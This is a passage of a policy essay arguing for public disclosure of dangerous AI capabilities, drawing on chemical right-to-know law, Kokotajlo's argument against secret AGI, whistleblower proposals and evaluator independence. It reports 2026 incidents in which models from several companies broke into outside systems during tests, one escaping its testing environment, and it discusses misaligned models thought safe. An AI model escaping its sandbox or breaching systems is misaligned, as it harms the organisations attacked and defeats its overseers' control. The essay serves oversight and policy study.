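This argument also applies to people whom the deliberative argument largely leaves out. Australians do not vote in American elections, so they gain little from a theory that requires American laws to have a justification American citizens can examine. But when an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australians had as strong a claim to hear about it as Americans would have had.

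The developer has the main duty to inform the public, because the evaluators did not create the danger. But if the developer says nothing and the evaluators' contract lets them publish, the evaluators may be the only people who can tell the public what it has a right to know.

The public's right to know can't cover every risk, because a company that had to announce every trivial fault would bury the serious ones. A disclosure law needs thresholds, and American chemical law has had them for decades.

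### What American factories must disclose

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,700 people and injured more than 500,000. A leak at a sister plant in West Virginia injured 134 people the following year. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

EPA's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025) explains what the law requires. A factory that releases more than a set amount of a listed chemical must notify state and local officials immediately, typically by telephone, and follow up in writing. Factories that keep large quantities of hazardous chemicals must report each year what they have, roughly how much and how they store it. Many must also report their releases for a free public database covering more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories. According to the Congressional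 Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* (2010), the public can generally see everything factories must report.

US law requires factories to tell the public about hazards, such as several tons of toxic gas stored on site, but not how they make their products. A company that claims a trade secret may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical, and must still say what general class it belongs to. Anyone can ask the EPA to overrule the claim, and in a medical emergency a doctor can get the chemical's name from the factory. Companies can't claim trade secrets when they report an emergency release. Someone who knowingly fails to report one can go to prison for up to five years, and citizens can sue companies that break some of the other rules.

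Few neighbours read these reports, but investors have reacted to them. The political economist James Hamilton found that on the day the first data came out in 1989, companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value.

An equivalent law for AI might require a company to report that it has a model that can do months of research, along with the model's results on standard tests and the safeguards in place. The company could keep its training methods secret. However, an AI capability is harder to report than the weight of a toxic gas, because researchers often disagree about how to measure it. News of a capability can also be an infohazard because it may encourage other companies to race for it, a risk that doesn't arise when a plant reports that it stores chlorine.

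### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the public should know much more about what AI companies have built. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guesses that there is typically a gap of three to nine months between the time a leading capability first exists and the time the public hears of it. He uses a demanding definition of AGI, as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. His argument runs roughly as follows:

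1. AGI will probably exist in secret for some months. Its builders will want to prolong the secrecy, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and officials who might shut them down.
2. During that time only a few dozen people will be responsible for finding out whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their worries to take seriously.
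3. Such a small group, working in a hurry, will probably miss something. The most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that its builders believe is safe.
4. Even if the system is safe, the people who control it will have unprecedented power and will be tempted to abuse it.

Many of the decisions he expects this group to make are about values. Should the system always be honest, or should it lie for the greater good? Whom should it obey if the company and the government disagree? As Dahl argued, technical knowledge cannot settle such questions.

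Kokotajlo gives no data for his guess of a three-to-nine-month gap, but a gap that long could matter a lot. Suppose the length of tasks that the best models can do doubles every four months. After a nine-month gap, the newest secret model could do tasks nearly five times as long as those the best publicly known model could do (2^(9/4) = 4.8). If AI sped up research so much that the doubling time fell to one month, the tasks would be about 500 times as long after the same gap.

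Unannounced models exist. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model behind the break-in in Australia was experimental, was for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI never intended to release it.

#### Hidden from Congress but not from Moscow

Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which he says officials hid from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but failed to hide from the Soviet Union. This is broadly right. By mid-1944, officials had told only a handful of congressional leaders about the project, which eventually cost about $2 billion. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about one of its plants in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos,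 gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design in 1945, before most members of Congress knew the project existed.

The American atomic bomb project shows that a project can be hidden from its own country's legislature and still fail to keep out spies. It doesn't show that secrecy from foreign rivals always fails, because American officials mainly wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and the Germans seem to have learned little about it. An elected president had also approved the project in wartime, and no AI company has comparable authority to hide what it is doing.

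Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to tell the White House about its work. If the president knew about the project and supported it, he might treat a whistleblower as a traitor, so telling him could make it harder for everyone else to find out.

#### Why he changed his mind, and what he proposes

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would intensify a race that the most reckless competitor might win. He now thinks the competitors will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He also used to believe the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

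He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Companies would publish the best test scores of their internal models once these reached a certain level, first voluntarily and then because the government required it. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model a company was using internally.

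He admits that these measures would let bad actors learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in the proposals than in the argument behind them. But he thinks people exaggerate the harm, since foreign spies will discover much of this anyway and a safety case doesn't help anyone build a model faster.

The cost seems highest for the plan to admit 10,000 researchers. If each had only one chance in 10,000 of misusing that access in a given year, and they acted independently, the chance that somebody would is

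1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%.

Monitoring might limit the damage, but publishing test scores and a safety case would be much safer and would give the public most of what it needs to know.

One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that publicity would give ordinary people any real influence. If a company announced what it had built and tried to let humanity decide what to do with it, the commenter expected that the American government would take over or that a vote would produce an almost random answer. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but thinks they would hear from a more representative range of people first. A right to know is worth having even if that is all it achieves. Residents who learn what a factory stores can complain, prepare for an accident or sue, even though they don't run the factory.

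### The employees who asked for a right to warn

When a company hides a danger, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously.

They wrote that AI companies had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from filling the gap. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet subject to any regulation. The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

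- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money an employee had already earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

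The letter is more cautious than its title suggests. The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

Allowing employees to speak is a poor substitute for requiring companies to disclose what they have built. An employee has to notice the danger and be willing to risk her career, and people then have to believe her. If she can't publish any documents, her claim that her employer has built something astonishing may sound like advertising.

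### How long the disclosures of 2026 took

Several companies' models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests or training in 2026. The dates show how long the companies knew about these dangers before the public did.

The Australian break-in, which affected a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, has the fullest record. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. It gives dates in Australian time, which probably explains why TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the breach and its discovery a day earlier.

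OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the company's own account of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the testing firm Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July.

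| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When officials heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its agents' role later that month |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic |
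| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Late July | Unclear | Mid-September or later, after a press report |

Australians waited 97 days to hear about the Medicare breach. OpenAI did not notice it for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling the Australian government. The government then had OpenAI's email for 14 days without telling the public.

OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026), but a company can warn someone before it has finished investigating. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. OpenAI emailed nine days later, but it used an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed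 the email for about 36 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded on 6 October that it had handled the incident badly.

By mid-September OpenAI had reportedly said it would make incidents public within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August was 28 August, before Altman met Marles.

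The Australian government was slow too. Its officials confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, but the prime minister's office did not hear until 19 September. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement" (Information Age). The agency was trying to control when Australians would hear about a failure of its own security as well as OpenAI's, though it may have had good reasons to coordinate, such as checking whether other agencies were affected.

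Google did not plan to tell the public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had written about them. Google had informed the affected companies and said it had also notified the authorities. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the intrusions had done no harm. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to find and report security weaknesses. But these three companies had issued no such invitation. Harmless incidents can also warn other people about harmful ones. If Google had published an account as soon as it knew, other companies that used the same testing firm could have checked their own tests.

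### What the law makes companies publish

Three laws now require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose some information about the models' risks. Each law makes part of that information public and gives the rest only to officials.

| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model at release, with a summary of their risk assessments | Summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
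| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large companies' safety plans, much as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 | A summary of the content used for training, and an official list of the models that pose systemic risks | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents without undue delay |

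California also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That covers lying and perhaps some softening, but it would be harder to punish an evaluator or company for carefully selecting true facts. The law also requires a form of second-order publicity. A company that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security must describe what kind of thing it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

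None of the three laws generally requires a company to tell the public when an unreleased model becomes dangerous. California's law comes closest. It requires companies to publish how they manage the risks of using models internally, but their assessments of those risks go to the state's emergency office. If the model that the thirty evaluators tested were never released, Californian officials might learn about its risks without voters hearing about them. The law therefore still mostly permits the gap that worries Kokotajlo.

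California's rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. A critical safety incident must involve death or injury, an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under this law. When a company does report an incident, the report is exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public gets only an anonymised annual summary. By contrast, EPA's *What is EPCRA?* explains that under the chemical law, officials must make written reports of emergency releases available to the public.

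California protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they report a danger to the authorities or inside the company. It does not give them the right, requested in the 2024 letter, to tell the public.

Australia may go further. Its government is reviewing whether to require AI companies to notify people of such breaches, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

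### Security, trade secrets and competition

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information, and the strongest is security. If OpenAI had announced the weakness in the Medicare website while the site was still online, criminals could have exploited it. That risk justified some delay in telling the public, but it was a reason to tell the Australian government sooner, since only the government could fix the weakness. Once the site was offline, security was a much weaker reason for silence.

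Even facts about hazards can help an attacker. In the late 1990s, American officials worried that terrorists would use factories' published estimates of how many people a worst-case accident could hurt. Congress and the agencies kept the most sensitive parts off the internet and let people read them in government reading rooms, where visitors could take notes but not make copies. A similar arrangement might suit a detailed account of how an AI model helped to design a weapon, though access would need to be much more restricted.

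Trade secrecy is a good reason for a company to hide its training methods, but it does little to justify hiding a danger. Disclosing a danger does sometimes reveal a trade secret, because rivals who learn what a model can do work out how to copy it. Chemical disclosure law requires companies to justify their secrecy claims and lets other people challenge them. It does not allow those claims in an emergency, when people near a leak need to know what they are breathing.

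Competition is a stronger argument against voluntary disclosure than against a law requiring it. A company that volunteers what its unreleased models can do informs its rivals and gets nothing in return. If all of them must disclose, each loses some of its advantage but learns about the others. Companies in countries without such a law would still benefit without disclosing anything themselves, so legislators have a reason to ask for test scores and risk assessments rather than anything that would help a foreign laboratory catch up.

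Disclosure rules can also penalise companies for looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it said were billions of training and evaluation runs. A company that never checked its records would have had nothing to report, and might have seemed safer. AI companies shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a dangerous capability by not testing for it, just as American factories can't avoid reporting a tank of chlorine by not looking inside.

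## Keeping some secrets with democratic consent

Even a strict disclosure law would leave some facts secret, such as a working method for getting an AI model to design a weapon. But the people who hold such secrets usually also decide what counts as a secret. Citizens would have to learn a secret to approve it, but they can approve the rules for keeping secrets, as second-order publicity requires, and have a say in who applies those rules.

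### What the rule should contain

A legislature should make the rule about which findings can be kept secret, because evaluators and companies may both benefit from secrecy and neither answers to voters. The legislature can't vote on every finding, so it would need to appoint a panel to apply the rule. An evaluator who wanted to withhold something would have to give the panel her reasons, much as the police have to give a judge their reasons for wanting a search warrant.

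The rule should list the permitted grounds for secrecy. Preventing theft or the making of weapons would qualify, but avoiding embarrassment or stopping legislators from passing a bad law would not. The panel should also hide as little of each finding as it can. It might let a group conceal how it got a model to do months of research, but not that the model did it.

Secrets should lapse unless the panel renews them. Suppose a panel wrongly hides a harmless finding 20% of the time and makes a new decision every 90 days. If its decisions are independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of harmless findings will still be secret after three decisions. But repeated review also makes the release of dangerous findings more likely. A panel that correctly protects a dangerous finding 90% of the time will protect it through all three decisions only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. For recipes, which stay dangerous longest,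 the rule could require a larger majority for release. Some members should also change between reviews, because the same people will tend to repeat their mistakes.

Somebody else should check the AI panel's decisions. When an American agency refuses to declassify a document, people can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. That appeals panel has released at least part of what the agency wanted to hide in most of the documents it has decided. This suggests that the agency holding a secret is a poor judge of whether to keep it, though not that most secrets are unjustified, since people presumably appeal against the weakest refusals. The AI panel should also publish yearly totals of the secrets it has approved, refused and allowed to lapse. Rivals would learn much less from these totals than from an announcement about a single finding.

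Finally, insiders need somewhere to appeal. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the law had named an official employees could take such information to, the two would have known what they were allowed to do, and OpenAI could have fairly complained about anyone who went elsewhere.

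### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In late 2011, American officials had to decide what to do about a dangerous finding in two bird flu studies that were about to appear in *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had done one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had done the other. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether publication might help somebody cause an epidemic.

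The board could only give advice. The health secretary appointed its voting members, who were mostly life scientists but included a retired judge and a former FBI scientist. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) recounts that in December the board recommended that the journals leave out key details because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) reports that members did not explain their reasons on the record until about the beginning of February.

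The plan was to give the missing details privately to researchers who needed them, but by the spring the government had no workable system for doing so. Meanwhile, a World Health Organization meeting of mostly influenza and public health specialists favoured full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NIH, it considered the revisions, the views of influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. This time it unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

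NSABB (2012) explained that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence suggested the findings could improve disease surveillance. The government accepted the advice in April, and both papers were out by the end of June.

Critics attacked both recommendations. The virologist Peter Palese objected to the first because he thought censorship would hold back research that could save lives. After the reversal, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted in the minority, complained to NIH that it had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. He thought the officials were more interested in getting out of an awkward situation than in weighing the risks. NIH rejected the charge, but it had a conflict of interest because it had funded both studies and ran the board.

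The board nevertheless published its reasons and a split vote, and changed its mind in public, which private information stewards rarely do. Officials who answered to an elected president made the government's decision. But the December advice had no expiry date, the board saw the papers only when the work was finished, and the researchers' funder chose whom the board would hear from. A panel for AI secrets should have its own budget and staff, and be able to call its own witnesses.

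### Who could review AI secrets

Five kinds of reviewer could do some of this work for AI.

| Reviewers | Who chooses them | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| A legislative committee, such as the US Senate's intelligence committee | Party leaders | Unclassified reports; secrets only after a committee vote, and a vote of the whole Senate if the president objects |
| A government AI institute | Officials, though companies decide whether to give it unreleased models | What the government and its agreements with companies allow |
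| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | The company | Nothing directly; the company publishes their report with redactions |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | Their own conclusions, with the company redacting confidential material; some need its approval |
| A citizens' panel, such as a Californian civil grand jury | Judges, who select a pool, and then usually a draw | Findings and recommendations, but not testimony |

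**Legislative committees** have the best claim to represent voters, but telling a few legislators a secret may achieve little. In May 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry if they learned how their government had secretly interpreted an anti-terrorism law, but the senators could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about the mass collection of telephone records. An AI committee would need to let a dissenting minority demand a fresh review. It would also need a legal right to see companies' results, whereas intelligence committees mostly oversee the government's own agencies.

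**Government institutes** know more about AI than committees do, but they depend on the government of the day. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes also depend on companies' cooperation, though better technology can make companies less wary of giving it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an AI auditing research institute. Google could not see AVERI's questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public never got a safety score. The method kept each side's secrets from the other, but it did not settle which results the public should see.

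Starting in 2028, Illinois will require each large AI developer to hire an auditor every year. The law passed the state's two legislative chambers 110–0 and 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, names everyone who worked on the audit, and discloses any conflicts of interest.

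These are useful protections, but the audit covers whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own safety plan, not whether its models are too dangerous. The company also decides what to redact. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it to justify each redaction, as California does, but allows redactions even in the copy that state officials request. The attorney general could sue over an unnecessary redaction but might have to do so without knowing what was removed. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

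The Act gives employees who manage risks a better channel by letting them report serious dangers to the attorney general. Large companies must also let them raise concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. These protections apparently don't cover outside evaluators.

**Embedded evaluators** work inside a company with access much like an employee's. When Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring them in, Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But in contract negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It has since given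 up any right to block METR's publications, but not its right to block those of its lowest tier of evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for evaluators' access or reporting. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposed some on the same day, 18 September, including that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have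 a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The first embedded evaluator therefore seems not to meet the Forum's proposed standards.

A separate review by METR shows that access can let outsiders assess a company's progress, but redaction can make their findings harder for others to check. METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and concluded in November that the pace had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR was free to state its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's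 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

He may be right about the roadmap. But the same redactions that protect the public from a race also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and nobody outside the company decided which purpose justified each redaction.

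METR's access did expose a case of softening. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

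Evaluators who need a company's goodwill may soften their own reports. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators back had affected some of their judgements in drafting and redacting the report (Reuters). A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

**Citizens' panels** seem never to have examined confidential evidence about an AI model. The closest precedent is California's civil grand juries. Every county assembles one each year, usually with 19 members, to investigate local government. Jurors can question officials in private and read confidential records, and the bodies they criticise must reply publicly. Jurors are disproportionately retired, because few other people can spare a year. A panel on AI secrets would need to pay its members properly and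 sit for shorter periods. It should also learn only what it needs to, because if each of twelve members had the same 2% chance of leaking a secret within a year as the thirty evaluators, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. The panel could decide whether a capability should be public without learning how to reproduce it.

### Publishing a disagreement

Any of these reviewers could still give the public a single, carefully managed message. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, offers a different model. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A legislator who read that would know there was no expert consensus to defer to.

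Governments nominate an advisory panel for the report, but the report's writers have the final say. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' main climate reports line by line. This approval process gives governments a reason to accept the science, but it also lets them weaken the wording.

The report would be more useful if it gave the number of experts who hold each view. "Some experts" could mean five people or fifty, and a reader can't tell whether the cautious ones specialize in the relevant risk. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did better by publishing percentages. The report also relies mainly on evidence that is already public, so it can't show how people would disagree about a result only thirty of them have seen. To show that, the evaluators would have to publish how their own views differed. METR acknowledged some internal disagreement in its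 November assessment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but most of the key evidence was missing, so readers could not decide which side they agreed with.

### When the reviewers all know each other

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that even reviewers with full editorial control may not be independent. Bak-Coleman traced connections between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, had worked for OpenAI, for a philanthropic fund and for a research centre that effective altruist donors supported. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for the companies' inspections.

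He does not show that any evaluator changed a finding to please a donor, and he says his concern is the structure rather than anyone's intentions. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models (NDTV). Still, he holds METR to its own standard, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less if they knew about a conflict of interest. Many reasonable people probably would. A reviewer who shares the evaluators' outlook also adds little support to their claim, for the same reason that a lenient checker adds little to an expert's secret argument.

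The usual reply is that nobody else has the skill. According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. If we exclude everyone who has worked for them, or for charities interested in the subject, there may be hardly anyone left who can interpret a difficult test. Accenture is an example of the problem, because it comes from outside the safety movement but does business with the company it will evaluate.

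This is a good argument for letting insiders run tests, but a poor one for letting them decide what stays secret. A judge doesn't need to know how to pick a lock to decide whether the police should publish a burglar's technique. The panel would need experts to explain how a finding could be misused, and it could hear from experts who disagreed. Even insiders' skill at testing is less certain than the reply suggests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively.

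The shortage may also be temporary. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues describe an influx of people into the field, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on it over five years. The FRONTIER Act, a bill the Fortune article supports, would create a market for independent checks.

Problems with evaluators' funding are easier to fix than problems with their expertise. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law. A legislature could use a similar fee to pay evaluators and have a public body assign them, so that neither companies nor donors chose who examined whom. Stricter terms have some support beyond the usual circle. Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the 2023 extinction statement, both signed the evaluators' letter, which asks companies to embed several organisations with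 different expertise and let them report how their conclusions differ.

### The thirty evaluators with a law behind them

Suppose a legislature has adopted the best version of this design. A public body assigned the thirty evaluators to the developer and pays them from a fee on the industry. A panel of nine makes decisions about secrecy. A judge chairs it, and the other members are three specialists with no ties to the developer or to the evaluators' past donors, and five citizens chosen by lot. A legislative committee can see whatever the panel sees.

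When the group finds that the model can do months of research unaided, it must tell the panel and the committee within a week. The developer asks the panel to hide everything. Some evaluators agree because they fear a race, while others worry that legislators will pass a foolish ban.

The panel immediately rejects the worry about a ban, since the rule does not allow secrecy for that purpose. It takes the worry about a race more seriously and asks the specialists what rival laboratories already know. They say at least two rivals probably have similar models. The panel lets the group withhold its method for 90 days, with a fresh decision at the end. It also lets the group withhold the capability itself for 14 days while the developer improves its security.

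The group then publishes the result, explains why the model falls short of some definitions of AGI, and says that it has withheld the method with the panel's permission. Eight evaluators think the danger is greater than the others do, and they add a dissent. The committee considering the licensing law votes yes, though it would have voted no without this result. Evaluators who think the law is a mistake can publicly tell the committee why, and other people can respond.

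An evaluator who thought 14 days was too long could appeal to a court sitting in private and keep her job while it decided. If the panel had kept the capability secret for longer, the committee would still have known about it before the vote, and voters could have judged both bodies' decisions once the secrecy expired.
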